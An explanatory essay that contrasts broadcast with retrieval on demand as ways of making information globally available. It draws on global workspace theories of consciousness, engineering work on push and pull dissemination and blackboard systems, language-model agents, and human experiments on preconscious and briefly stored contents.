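# Broadcast and Retrieval on Demand as Two Forms of Global Availability

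## Two ways for information to be available

A piece of information is globally available when many different processes in a system can use it for reasoning, action, memory and report. Several theories of consciousness hold that a mental content, such as a perception or a thought, is conscious when it is globally available. But "available" can describe two rather different arrangements, both of which occur in an ordinary office.

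A meeting has moved from three o'clock to four. The organiser can announce the new time to her ten colleagues or write it in a shared file that each of them may open. Either way, the news is available to all ten, in the sense that any of them could plan around it or pass it on to a visitor. All ten hear the announcement, but only those who open the file learn the new time from it, and a colleague who is sure that the meeting starts at three has no particular reason to look. The advantage of the file is that someone who was out of the room can still read it an hour later.

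The announcement is an example of broadcast, which delivers a selected content to all or most consumers without their having to ask for it. A consumer is any process that could use a content, such as a brain system, a module in a program, a circuit in a network, an AI agent or, as here, a person. The file is an example of retrieval on demand, in which a content stays in a store and reaches a consumer only when that consumer issues a matching query. To issue such a query, the consumer must already have some information, which psychologists call a cue. In the office, the cue is knowing that the file exists and suspecting that the time may have changed.

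### Access, experience and the workspace

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished two of the things philosophers call "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Access consciousness is a functional property, the availability of a content for reasoning and for the rational guidance of speech and action. Block's full definition, which Stoljar quotes in *In Praise of Poise*, requires the content to be "poised" for these uses, and Stoljar takes being poised to be a kind of disposition. Being disposed to use a content is not obviously the same as having received it, so the definition does not by itself settle whether the content must be broadcast or only be retrievable on demand.

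In 2025 Mudrik and colleagues called the distinction conceptually confused, arguing that Block had mistaken two necessary conditions of consciousness for two types of it. Phillips replies in *In defense of a distinction* (2026) that even if we restate everything in terms of conditions, we can still ask whether a state can meet one condition without the other. Block thinks it can, and argues that people experience certain short-lived memories without having cognitive access to them. Phillips's reply seems right as far as it goes, and Mudrik and colleagues accept that the two concepts are not identical. Broadcast and retrieval are both primarily ways of arranging access, and whether either has anything to do with experience is a further question.

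The best-known answer to that question comes from a family of theories in which information becomes conscious by being broadcast to specialised modules from a limited-capacity channel, the global workspace. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains the idea in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* A mind contains many processes that work largely in isolation. One turns incoming sound into recognisable words, and another turns the intention to type a word into finger movements. When Schwitzgebel tries to recall ancient Chinese philosophers, some process retrieves the name "Zhuangzi" from memory without also retrieving German philosophers and dog breeds. Once the name comes to mind, he can say it, type it, reason from it or picture the man.

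That example contains both arrangements, since a query to a very large store returns one name, which then spreads. Schwitzgebel's wording also contains both. He explains being in the workspace as being available to influence a wide range of processes, and a sentence later, in a phrase from Mashour and colleagues, as being "widely broadcast to other processors in the brain". In everyday cases the two descriptions apply to the same contents. Only the first applies to a content that any process could fetch but none has fetched. Workspace theorists describe a similar case when they call a content preconscious, meaning that it is strong enough to enter the workspace but has not entered it.

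### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, a word or part of a word at a time. Its context window is the text it processes when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. The new meeting time can affect what the model writes next only if it is in the context window or the model learned it in training.

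An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs repeatedly so that it can work through a task in many steps. The model reaches the outside world through tool calls. It writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search a database or open a file, and the program carries out the request and puts the result into the context window. An agent with access to the shared file is therefore like the colleague at her desk. It can look up the new time with one tool call, but the new time has no effect until the agent makes that call.

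When several agents work together, an orchestrator (an agent or an ordinary program) often assigns the work and collects the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its Research system this way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel. The company said that such designs were not a good fit at the time for tasks in which all agents must share the same context. Splitting work among several context windows makes room for more information in total, but a fact in one window is not yet in the others.

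### Five differences

Engineers faced the choice between broadcasting information and storing it for retrieval long before language models, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them. Franklin and Zdonik's *A Framework for Scalable Dissemination-Based Systems* (1997) begins with the example of election night on the early web. Millions of people want the same few numbers. Each of them keeps sending requests to one server, mostly to learn that nothing has changed, and the server sends identical data to each of them separately until it slows down or crashes. Their analysis and workspace theorists' accounts of the brain together give five features on which broadcast and retrieval differ.

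| Feature | Broadcast | Retrieval on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transfer | The sender | The consumer |
| Need for a cue | None | The consumer must know enough to ask |
| Consumers reached at once | All or most | Usually the one that asked |
| Time | One delivery, however many consumers there are | A query, a search and a reply, with queues when many ask |
| Limit on capacity | The shared channel | The number and quality of queries, and the search |

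Engineers call a transfer a "pull" if the consumer starts it and a "push" if the sender does. Who starts a transfer is a separate question from when it happens. A stock price service can push on a schedule, such as every hour, or in response to events, such as a price change. A consumer can also pull on a schedule by issuing an automatic query, which it makes at every step by design, whether or not it has a reason to ask. This is still formally retrieval, because the consumer starts the transfer, but it avoids the weakness of the shared file, which is that nobody may think to open it.

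The need for a cue is probably the most important of the five. Clients that pull can obtain only what they "know to ask for", as Franklin and Zdonik put it, so they may miss new items and changes to old ones. Pushing moves the need for knowledge to the sender, which has to guess what the clients want. A bad guess wastes capacity on irrelevant items and, worse, may mean that an item a client needs arrives late or not at all.

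A sender that cannot guess who will need its information can send it to everybody. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global workspace dynamics*, defend broadcasting in the brain on this ground and compare it to a fire alarm. An alarm should set off a widespread response because nobody can fully know beforehand which responders will have something to do. Each responder then interprets the general signal in the light of local conditions. The comparison suits new and unpredictable events. It fits less well when only one known consumer will ever need a fact, since the sender could send it to that consumer alone.

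A network message can go to a single machine, to a list of known recipients, or out over a medium on which anyone may listen, in which case the sender does not know who the recipients are. The number of recipients does not depend on who starts the transfer. If a colleague calls across the office to ask when the meeting is and the organiser answers aloud, everybody hears the answer although only one person asked. Franklin and Zdonik describe the same thing on a shared link, where clients can "snoop" on the answers to other clients' requests and so obtain data they never requested. Workspace theorists disagree about intermediate cases. Schwitzgebel contrasts Stanislas Dehaene, for whom entry into the workspace is all or nothing, with Daniel Dennett, who compared consciousness to fame and allowed that a content can be famous with some processes and unknown to others.

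Telling everybody at once avoids a period when only some people have the news, which separate retrievals can create. If the new meeting time is only in the file, then at half past two some colleagues know it and others still have the old one, so they may make incompatible plans. Even if all ten would open the file by the evening, that is too late for a meeting at four.

Broadcast is quick in the brain, where Baars and colleagues put the duration of a single broadcast at roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. In networks, whether it is faster than retrieval on demand depends on the load. Franklin and Zdonik report a comparison over a database of 1,000 items, some much more popular than others, with the wait measured as the number of items that passed on the channel before the one a client wanted. When the server sent out all the items in rotation, with popular ones more often, the wait was the same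 for any number of clients. When clients sent requests, the wait was very short under light load, but it rose steeply as the number of clients grew and levelled off at about 500 items, which was longer than with the rotation. It levelled off only because the server broadcast its replies, so that clients could use the answers to one another's requests. With a separate reply to each client, the wait would have kept growing. These results make a strong case for broadcasting when many consumers have overlapping needs.

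Retrieval on demand has the advantage in capacity. A broadcast channel carries the same thing to everyone, so each item occupies the channel for all consumers, including those with no use for it. Baars and colleagues think that a conscious moment holds only one to four unrelated items, and that global broadcasts interfere with each other so that only one can occur in any period of 100 to 200 milliseconds. That allows at most five to ten broadcasts a second. They suggest that the small capacity may be the biological trade-off for global access, but grant that its function still lacks a satisfactory explanation. A store such as the shared file can hold a thousand entries as easily as one. Retrieval is limited instead by how often consumers have occasion to search and how reliable the search is.

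### Mixed forms

Many working systems combine features from both columns of the table. The simplest combination is polling, in which a consumer asks at set intervals whether anything has changed. Franklin and Zdonik complain that many products sold as "push" in the 1990s actually used programmed polling. News seemed to reach the user without a request, but her machine was sending requests, and the server was as overloaded as before. So an observer who sees information regularly turn up where it is useful has to look at the mechanism to tell whether it was broadcast.

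In publish-subscribe messaging, the consumer asks once, in advance. *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (Eugster, Felber and colleagues, 2003) describes a subscriber registering an interest with an intermediary, the event service, which stores it. When a publisher later sends an event to the service, the service notifies every subscriber whose registered interest matches. The publisher need not know who the subscribers are or how many there are, and a subscriber who is disconnected at the time of publication can be notified afterwards. After registration, the arrangement behaves like broadcast to a chosen group. The subscriber must still supply the cue beforehand, so a colleague who subscribed to changes of room will not hear about a change of time.

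Eugster and colleagues contrast this with the tuple space, a shared store from the programming language Linda. Any program can put a record into the space, read a record there or take one out, and all machines have equal access to the whole space. This is a clear example of information that is globally available without being broadcast, since a program gets a record only if it looks for one. Some later tuple-space systems added notifications, which suggests that their designers found it inconvenient to depend on programs looking at the right moment.

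A notification can announce a change without including the new content. Web proxies keep local copies of pages, and in one scheme that Eugster and colleagues mention, a proxy that downloads a page is notified if the original changes, so it can fetch the new version. The office equivalent is a message reading "the schedule has changed, see the file". This removes the main obstacle to retrieval, which is that nobody suspects a change, but each reader must still open the file to learn the new schedule.

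The blackboard of Hearsay-II is the mixed form with the closest historical connection to theories of consciousness. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, in the 1970s. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) that it interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly. Its parts, called "knowledge sources", were independent programs. One proposed syllables from segments of sound, another proposed words from syllables, and others assembled phrases. Each wrote its guesses on the blackboard, a global database where any other could read or modify them, rather than calling the other programs.

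In Hearsay-II, each knowledge source declares in advance the basic kinds of situation it responds to, so it does not have to check the blackboard repeatedly. When a monitor detects a relevant change on the board, it queues an activity for that knowledge source and passes on pointers to the change. A scheduler estimates how useful each waiting activity would be and runs the one with the highest priority. Once running, the knowledge source can search the board for more complicated patterns. Erman and colleagues remark in a footnote that this turns a polling action into an "interrupt-driven" one, which is more efficient, and that the gain grows with the number of knowledge sources.

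On the five features, then, Hearsay-II is neither a loudspeaker nor a passive file. The signal that something has changed goes out without a request, to the programs whose declared interests match. The programs fetch the wider detail themselves. One of them, which rated the credibility of hypotheses, had an interest in every new or modified hypothesis at any level, and for that program the blackboard came close to a broadcast. The board itself held many rival guesses at once, so it was no bottleneck; the scarce resource was processing time, which the scheduler rationed. This bears on the theory because Baars and colleagues describe a blackboard program that recognised nearly 1,000 spoken words, which matches Hearsay-II closely, as the first global workspace architecture. An ancestor of the workspace idea therefore relied a good deal on retrieval. (Engineers have since built blackboards for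 groups of language models.)

A recent experiment combines the two arrangements in the opposite order, with broadcast first and retrieval second. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained a very small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose modules can communicate only through a shared workspace. One module can read who holds which object, and another can read where each person is. The model needs both to answer "Where is the football?" In each round, every module receives the same broadcast, and the two reading modules then query their own memories. Because this happens every round, the queries are automatic in the sense above, but the broadcast changes their content.

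To find out what the location module did with the message, He and Wu replaced it with a message from a different input. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the location module ignored the new message, the answer would still be "room". If the module passed on a finished answer from the message, the answer would be "kitchen". If it took the name Bill from the message and looked him up in its own records, the answer would be "hospital". Across 2,048 such cases, the models gave the third kind of answer 97 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent without the swap, so the broadcast was acting as a cue. Restoring only the location module's original queries undid the effect in all but one case.

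The model is tiny, and He and Wu made the workspace the only route between modules, so the result shows what such an arrangement can do, not how common it is. They didn't specify how a message would act inside the module that received it. It could have affected the answer directly through the module's internal state, but the route through the queries emerged in training. They also trained a version in which a single module could read all the records, and its broadcast went nearly unused. Delivering information to every consumer therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them will use it.

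### The chance that a consumer uses a fact

One can put these considerations into a small calculation. For a consumer to use a fact by retrieval, three things have to go right in turn:

P(use) = P(ask) × P(find, if asked) × P(apply, if found)

With broadcast, once the fact has won a place on the channel, there are two:

P(use) = P(delivered) × P(apply, if delivered)

Suppose a colleague in the office has a 0.3 chance of opening the file before the meeting, a 0.9 chance of finding the entry if she opens it, and a 0.9 chance of acting on the entry if she finds it, since she may forget it. Her chance of using the new time is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. If the announcement is instead certain to reach everyone, and she is just as likely to act on it, her chance is 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. Nearly all of the gap comes from the low chance that she opens the file, which she has no reason to do.

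The gap widens when several consumers need the same fact. Suppose a meeting can go ahead only if three people all turn up at four, and they act independently. The chance that all three use the fact is 0.243³, about 1.4 per cent, with the file, and 0.9³, about 73 per cent, with the announcement. If instead one common prompt decides whether all three open the file or none does, the chance of asking is counted once rather than three times, and the file's figure rises to about 16 per cent.

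The formula also applies to the mixed forms. An automatic query sets the chance of asking to 1, which raises one consumer's chance of using the fact to 0.81, close to the figure for broadcast. A notice of the change also raises the chance of asking, but less reliably. Repeated opportunities help too. A colleague with three independent occasions to open the file, each with a 0.3 chance, has about a 0.66 chance of opening it at least once, which raises her chance of using the fact to about 0.53. Broadcast can also become less effective if people stop paying attention. In an office with forty announcements a day, the chance of acting on any one of them could fall far below 0.9, and below 0.243 the file would do better.

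So far we have assumed that the fact was selected for broadcast. That is a large assumption, because a broadcast channel carries few items, and an item that isn't selected reaches nobody. Suppose there is room to announce four of twenty facts, and each is equally likely to be selected. Our fact then has a 0.2 chance of selection, and a given colleague's chance of using it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is lower than the 0.243 from the file. With these figures, broadcast gives a single colleague a better chance of using the fact only if the chance of selection exceeds 0.27.

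Broadcast does better than the file, however, when all three people must attend. Their joint chance under broadcast is 0.2 × 0.729, or about 15 per cent, which is about ten times the figure for the file, and broadcast stays ahead until the chance of selection drops to about 2 per cent. This is because selection has to succeed only once for all three, whereas with the file each of them has to think of asking. Broadcast therefore suits facts that many consumers must act on together, and a store suits the much larger number of facts that any one consumer may want some day. Real selection is also not random. A good selector would favour the change of meeting time over the new brand of coffee, and the value of a broadcast channel depends heavily on how well its selector does this.

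A designer can use both methods. If the organiser enters every item in the file and announces a few, a colleague's chance of using a given item is 0.18 from the announcement plus 0.8 × 0.243 from the file when there is no announcement, or about 0.37. This is higher than with either method alone, provided that people do not open the file less often because they rely on announcements. Franklin and Zdonik studied a network of this kind, in which the server divided a fixed broadcast capacity between items sent on a schedule and items clients had requested.

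## What global workspace theories mean by broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book, *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. Ten years later Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and a colleague proposed a version for the brain, the global neuronal workspace hypothesis, which identifies the kind of nerve cell that could do the broadcasting. Researchers have since restated both many times. They agree on the main steps, but their wordings differ on whether the workspace sends its content to the modules or holds it where the modules can get it, and few seem to have regarded this as a choice.

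### One cycle

Suppose a woman is reading a novel while a forgotten pan burns on the stove. Separate systems in her brain recognise the printed words, keep her balanced in the chair and analyse the smell, all at once. These systems are the modules, which some authors call processors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, note that Dehaene's 1998 model had five main ones, for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement. Much of what modules do is unconscious. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), treat this as one of three findings that any theory of consciousness must accommodate. The others are that consciousness requires attention, and that certain tasks require consciousness, such as keeping information in mind or combining operations in a new way.

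The modules produce far more information than the workspace can carry, so their contents compete. In Baars's account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise it, each signal has a level of activation, which modules can raise by supporting the same signal and attention raises further. An urgent signal can displace what a person is attending to, even if it begins unconsciously, as when the smell of burning interrupts someone absorbed in a novel. Binocular rivalry is a standard demonstration of this competition: when each eye sees a different image, people experience the two images alternately rather than together.

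One content then enters the workspace. Dehaene (2026), summarising Baars's model in a lecture, says that only one coalition of processors sends its outputs there at a time. In the neural version, the content enters suddenly, in a process Dehaene's group calls ignition.

*Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) attributes the next step, the broadcast, to neurons with long fibres that link distant parts of the brain in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex but occur in many other regions. They carry information about the smell to the systems for memory, speech and movement without a request from any of them.

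Some evidence suggests that contents do reach modules with no obvious use for them. Mashour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sanchez and colleagues, who trained programs to tell from brain activity whether a person had perceived a sight, a sound or a touch. The programs could detect from visual areas that someone had heard a sound, which is information those areas seem to have no reason to request. However, the programs only distinguished perceived stimuli from unperceived ones and did not identify what the person heard. A general rise in alertness that spread to visual areas might also explain the result. Mashour and colleagues say only that the result is compatible with global broadcasting.

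Finally, the modules respond. The woman's memory system recalls the pan, her motor system prepares to get up, and her language system can produce the sentence "Something's burning". Baars and colleagues add that the receiving networks send signals back to the source. They explain why by extending their fire alarm comparison, in which a fire department that hears a general alarm can locate its source and then communicate much more specifically. A broadcast can thus begin by reaching every module and continue as an exchange among the few involved in the response.

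In Baars's 1988 account, these replies also help keep a content in the workspace, because activation alone cannot keep it there without positive feedback from the modules that received it. This helps to explain why people stop noticing a constant hum. Once the hum contains nothing new for the receivers, they stop sending feedback and the hum fades from consciousness. The receivers therefore affect how long a broadcast lasts, although they did not request it.

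### A channel or a store

In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network, through which brain regions gather and distribute information. In his account, the workspace is not a unit that stores or processes information, and he warns against picturing it as a noticeboard where the winning content sits. In the office with the changed meeting time, Shanahan's workspace would be whatever carries the organiser's voice across the room, and nobody could go back to consult it later.

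Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe something closer to the noticeboard. They call the workspace a "central repository" of information available to the processors, and they think it also works on its contents, for example by making them consistent with one another. A module could in principle consult a repository, so their description is more compatible with retrieval than Shanahan's. However, they too say that the workspace transmits information back.

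The neural version has features of both. Mashour and colleagues call the workspace a distributed "router", a piece of network equipment, but they also say that it sustains a content over time. Sustaining a content differs from storing it in the shared file because the neurons for that content keep sending signals to other regions while they are active, whereas an entry in the file affects nobody until someone opens it.

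A theorist can hold that the workspace sends information without holding that every module receives all of it. The workspace would then be more like a router, which directs messages to particular destinations, than a loudspeaker. Mashour and colleagues say that workspace neurons can selectively mobilise or suppress individual processors. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reading, a 2022 definition by Juliani and colleagues goes further, with attention controlling both what enters the workspace and what leaves it for the modules.

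### Sent to modules or available to them

Butlin and colleagues (2023), as quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, proposed four conditions for a global workspace. One is "global broadcast", the "availability of information in the workspace to all modules". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), similarly describes a clearing-house that gathers information from modules and makes it accessible to them. Taken literally, both wordings cover information that a module could fetch but has not.

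In other wordings, the content must be delivered. In Shanahan's version, the winning coalition broadcasts information "back out to the entire set of specialists". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a workspace that delivers its content to every receiver "so that any processor can read it". Their description appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses to research at Anthropic. In the same set, Butlin and three co-authors modify the 2023 conditions so that information in the workspace "is sent to all modules". They add that this picture of the brain is contested and probably idealised. Their stricter wording describes what the theory claims, and they don't commit to its being true of people.

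Mashour and colleagues describe broadcast both as sending information and as making it accessible, and they connect the two. In their summary of Baars, broadcasting makes information available to many processors, and the resulting wide accessibility constitutes conscious experience. Sending is then only a means, so any other way of making information equally accessible ought to do just as well. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that broadcast is essential. A defender of broadcast can reply that delivered information is accessible in a stronger sense, because it is already at the processor, which needs no cue to get it.

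Suppose an office has a whiteboard with room for four lines. The manager writes only the most important news on it, and anyone may walk over and read it, but nobody announces it. The whiteboard has the limited capacity and selective entry that a workspace should have. Whether it also has global broadcast depends on whether broadcast means sending information to everyone or only making it available to them.

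| Source | Wording | Does the whiteboard qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin and colleagues, 2023 | "availability of information in the workspace to all modules" | Yes |
| Chalmers | Makes information accessible to modules | Yes |
| Mashour and colleagues | Broadcasting makes information widely accessible | It has the result without the means |
| Dehaene and colleagues | Broadcasting to receivers "so that any processor can read it" | No, since reading comes after delivery |
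| Shanahan | Broadcast "back out to the entire set of specialists" | No |
| Butlin and colleagues, 2026 | Information "is sent to all modules" | No |

A single verb is weak evidence of what a definition means. Butlin and colleagues named their 2023 condition "global broadcast", so they may well have had delivery in mind, and in a brain with the long connections that Mashour and colleagues describe, delivery and availability normally go together. The wording matters when someone applies a definition to a system that makes information available without delivering it. Even then, much depends on how often the consumers look. If every employee read the whiteboard once a minute, as an automatic query, the news would spread almost as it does in a broadcast, and a definition that excluded this office but admitted one with a loudspeaker would rest on a rather small difference.

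The same ambiguity affects Block's notion of access consciousness. The definition Stoljar quotes uses the word "poised", while Butlin and colleagues quote Block as requiring a content to be "broadcast for free use in reasoning".

### Translation for every module, delivery to some

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020), the most detailed engineering proposal, divides broadcast into two parts. The problem it addresses is that modules represent things in different internal codes. An image network has one list of numbers for a tiger, and a language network has another for the word "tiger". The paper proposes a shared code between them, trained so that translating from one module's code into another's and back returns the original.

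In VanRullen and Kanai's proposal, when attention connects a module to the workspace, the workspace makes an internal copy of the module's current content and automatically translates it into the codes of all the other modules. The translations arrive at internal copies of those modules inside the workspace. A module receives its translation only if it is also connected at the time. For the others, the information is "available" (VanRullen and Kanai's quotation marks) in a suitable format. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise this step as a broadcast into every other module, which is a stronger claim than VanRullen and Kanai's.

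Their psychological reason for this is that people do not always picture what they think about, put it into words or act on it. The sight of a tiger might produce one translation in the code for speech and another in the code for running away, with only the second reaching its module.

The scheme works like an office where an interpreter translates each announcement into every department's language and leaves it in that department's in-tray, and a manager decides which trays to empty. It resembles broadcast in that no department has to ask for a translation or know that there is news. But most of the trays may stay full, so the scheme would not count as broadcast under a definition that requires every module to receive the content. It isn't retrieval on demand either, because the attention mechanism makes the connection without needing a query from the module.

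### How many modules must receive the content

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that "all modules" is too strict in any case. They propose that, if global workspace theory is correct, a system is phenomenally conscious just in case it meets four conditions:

1. It contains modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the activity of the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the outcome.
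3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent at a time and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to "sufficiently many" of the modules.

This assumes the theory is about experience, which is disputed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that some think the theory explains only access consciousness, while its proponents answer that global availability is central to what people mean by experience.

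Their argument for "sufficiently many" is a thought experiment about a conscious system whose workspace exchanges information with every module. If we add one module that can send information to the workspace but cannot receive any, the system no longer broadcasts to all its modules. It would be very odd if this addition made the system unconscious, so broadcast to all modules cannot be necessary for consciousness.

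That seems right as an objection to the literal word "all", but a defender of the strict condition can easily answer it. Dehaene and colleagues write of broadcasting to all *receiving* processors, and a module that only sends is not one, so adding it doesn't violate their condition. The thought experiment also adds a module without removing anything. If we instead cut the links from the workspace back to the modules in a ten-module system, one at a time, no single cut would seem likely to end consciousness. After ten cuts, however, the workspace would only collect information and broadcast none of it, and on any version of the theory the system would not be conscious. We can't use intuitions about one module more or less to find where in the series the change occurs.

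Very small systems raise a related difficulty. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), two outlying neurons connected to a small workspace with feedback loops would meet the theory's functional criteria. If "sufficiently many" means a large enough share of the modules, this network passes, since its workspace can reach both. If it means a large enough number, the network presumably fails, but that number then has to be specified. One can avoid the problem by adopting what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a cautious interpretation, on which the theory covers only healthy adult humans, in whom broadcast is sufficient for consciousness.

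It may be better to define "sufficiently many" by what the broadcast is for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list four uses of consciousness: sorting important information from unimportant, making information coherent, coordinating modules, and correcting errors. Coordination requires shared information to reach the modules working on a shared problem, but not every input module. In the conscious agent they design around a language model, the perception module sends to the workspace but receives nothing back, while the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans send and receive. Baars's feedback requirement suggests that there must also be enough receivers to keep a content in the workspace.

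None of this decides between broadcast and retrieval, because the added module neither receives information nor asks for it. A more relevant variant would keep every module connected but stop the workspace from sending information, so that each module had to read it from the workspace. If every module read the workspace at every moment, each would get almost the same information at almost the same time as under broadcast, and it is hard to believe that the person would lose consciousness. If each module read it only when it had a reason to, the smell of burning could enter the workspace while her motor system went on holding the novel. Intuition is a poor guide to whether she would still experience the smell. But her modules would be less well coordinated than if they read constantly, so reading on demand loses something useful by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own test.

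### Queries inside the cycle

Retrieval still has a regular place in the theory. Another of the 2023 conditions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote alongside the broadcast condition, is that a system can use its workspace "to query modules in succession to perform complex tasks". One module it can query is long-term memory, which was among the five in Dehaene's 1998 model and is also on VanRullen and Kanai's list of possible modules.

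The woman with the burning pan needs at least two cycles. In the first, the smell wins the competition and the workspace broadcasts it. The broadcast reaches her memory along with the other receiving systems, and the smell acts as a cue that retrieves the memory of the pan she put on half an hour ago. That memory then competes with the novel and the smell itself for the workspace. If it wins, a second broadcast makes the pan available to the systems that plan, speak and move.

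VanRullen and Kanai describe how a machine could do this. The workspace uses its representation of the current task to send out a query. Each candidate input has a key, a sort of label, and when a key matches the query, attention connects the input's module to the workspace and brings its information in. Very strong or surprising inputs have a "master key" that gets them in regardless of the query. The smell of burning would enter with a master key, and the memory of the pan would enter because its key matched the query. Once either is in, the workspace translates it for all the other modules. The workspace issues its query on behalf of the whole system, whereas in the shared-file arrangement a single consumer issues the query and receives the answer.

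Shanahan built a working example, a controller for a simulated robot. The robot stands among three coloured cylinders and can see only the one in front of it. The controller first rehearses a right turn internally, and learned associations call up an image of the red cylinder the robot would then expect to see. If the robot has learned that red cylinders are bad, a component modelled on the amygdala lowers the priority of turning right. The controller then rehearses a left turn, which calls up an image of a blue cylinder, and if blue is good enough, the robot turns left. During these rehearsals, the workspace sends information to several simulated cortical areas, and a mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia selects which area's activity returns to the workspace. The robot uses its past learning at every step, but what it has learned becomes widely available only through selection and broadcast.

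He and Wu's small language model shows the same sequence as far as the lookup, where the broadcast name cued the location module's own records. The step that matters for the theory is the next one, in which the answer competes for a place in the workspace. Information that loses this competition can still have effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report from Baars that when people attend to one of two conversations, words in the ignored one can influence how they understand an ambiguous word such as "bank" in the other. The ignored word has then reached the system that interprets speech, but the listener is not conscious of it.

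Retrieval and broadcast are therefore successive stages in the theory, and a system can retrieve an item without broadcasting it. To find out whether it broadcasts the item, one has to trace where the item goes after retrieval. If the woman's memory of the pan had reached only her motor system, she might have walked to the kitchen without being able to say why.

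## Human evidence on contents that can be recalled but have not been broadcast

A woman is reading her email when a colleague asks her a question. She says "What?", but before he can repeat it she realises what he asked and answers. For a second or so she could have retrieved the question, but it had not yet been broadcast to the systems that plan and compose replies. Did she experience the question during that second, or only once she retrieved it?

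To produce contents that can be recalled but have not been broadcast, psychologists can show people something briefly and tell them afterwards which part matters. These experiments measure fairly well how much people can retrieve and for how long. They are less useful for determining what people experienced, because the usual evidence of experience is a report, and people must retrieve something before they can report it.

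### Subliminal, preconscious and conscious

Workspace theorists would say that the woman became conscious of the question only when she fetched it. *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two ways a stimulus can fail to become conscious. In subliminal processing, the stimulus is too weak, for instance because a second image (a "mask") follows so quickly that it cuts short the processing of the first. In preconscious processing, the stimulus is strong enough, but the person is attending to something else. The term "preconscious" comes from Freud, who used it for mental contents that can easily become conscious.

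On their account, a preconscious content stays active in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds. If the workspace becomes free in that time, the content can enter it late. Something like this happens when people do two tasks in quick succession and the second has to wait for the first. If another stimulus overwrites the buffer before attention arrives, the content never becomes conscious.

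A stimulus can produce strong brain activity and still go unseen. In the attentional blink, people who are busy with one target miss a second one they would normally see. Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene recorded brain activity during this task in 2005. For about 180 milliseconds, the response to a missed word was large and almost indistinguishable from the response to a seen word. Yet participants gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the one they used when there was no word. In experiments of this type, responses to seen and missed stimuli diverge 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, mainly in parietal and frontal areas.

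Dehaene's group explains the difference by ignition, the step from preconscious to conscious. In their simulations, sensory areas excite frontal and parietal areas, which excite the sensory areas in return. Activity that exceeds a threshold amplifies itself until it fills a large network, while activity slightly below the threshold dies out. An ignited network can hold a content long after the stimulus has gone. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, put ignition at about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. They add that responses to a stimulus exactly at the threshold fall into two groups across trials, as if the network either ignited or did not.

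Preconscious contents are therefore a human case of retrieval on demand, in which attention retrieves the content and ignition starts the broadcast. Whether people experience these contents before the broadcast is a separate question. Dehaene and Naccache hold that they do not, because they define being conscious of information as its entry into the workspace. Dehaene and colleagues were more cautious in the 2006 paper. People in the attentional blink deny having seen anything, and the paper said that whether they had an experience they could not report did not seem, at that stage, to be a question science could address. The neuroscientists Victor Lamme and Semir Zeki attribute a form of consciousness to the same sensory activity, a disagreement that could persist even if both sides agreed about every brain recording.

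### Letters and rectangles

In 1960 George Sperling showed viewers grids of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for all the letters (whole report), viewers could name four or five, though they often said they had seen more. In partial report, a high, middle or low tone after the letters disappeared indicated which row to name. Viewers could then name about three of the four letters in that row. They did not know beforehand which row they would have to name, so about three letters from each row, or nine in all, must have been available when the tone sounded. When the tone was delayed by a second, the advantage over whole report had mostly gone.

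In terms of broadcast and retrieval, the tone is a cue to a store that holds about nine letters and loses them within a second. A viewer could retrieve any one of the three rows, but the three were not available together, because the other two faded while she named the first.

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme found a longer-lasting store in 2003. Their viewers saw a display of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the display again, in which one rectangle might have changed orientation. People are surprisingly bad at noticing such changes, a failure known as change blindness. Viewers did much better if a cue at any time during the grey interval pointed to the rectangle that might change. A cue given after the second display had appeared didn't help, which suggests that the new display had overwritten the memory of the old one. In one variant, the cue pointed first to a wrong rectangle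 and then to the right one. Viewers did just as well, so retrieving one rectangle left the others available.

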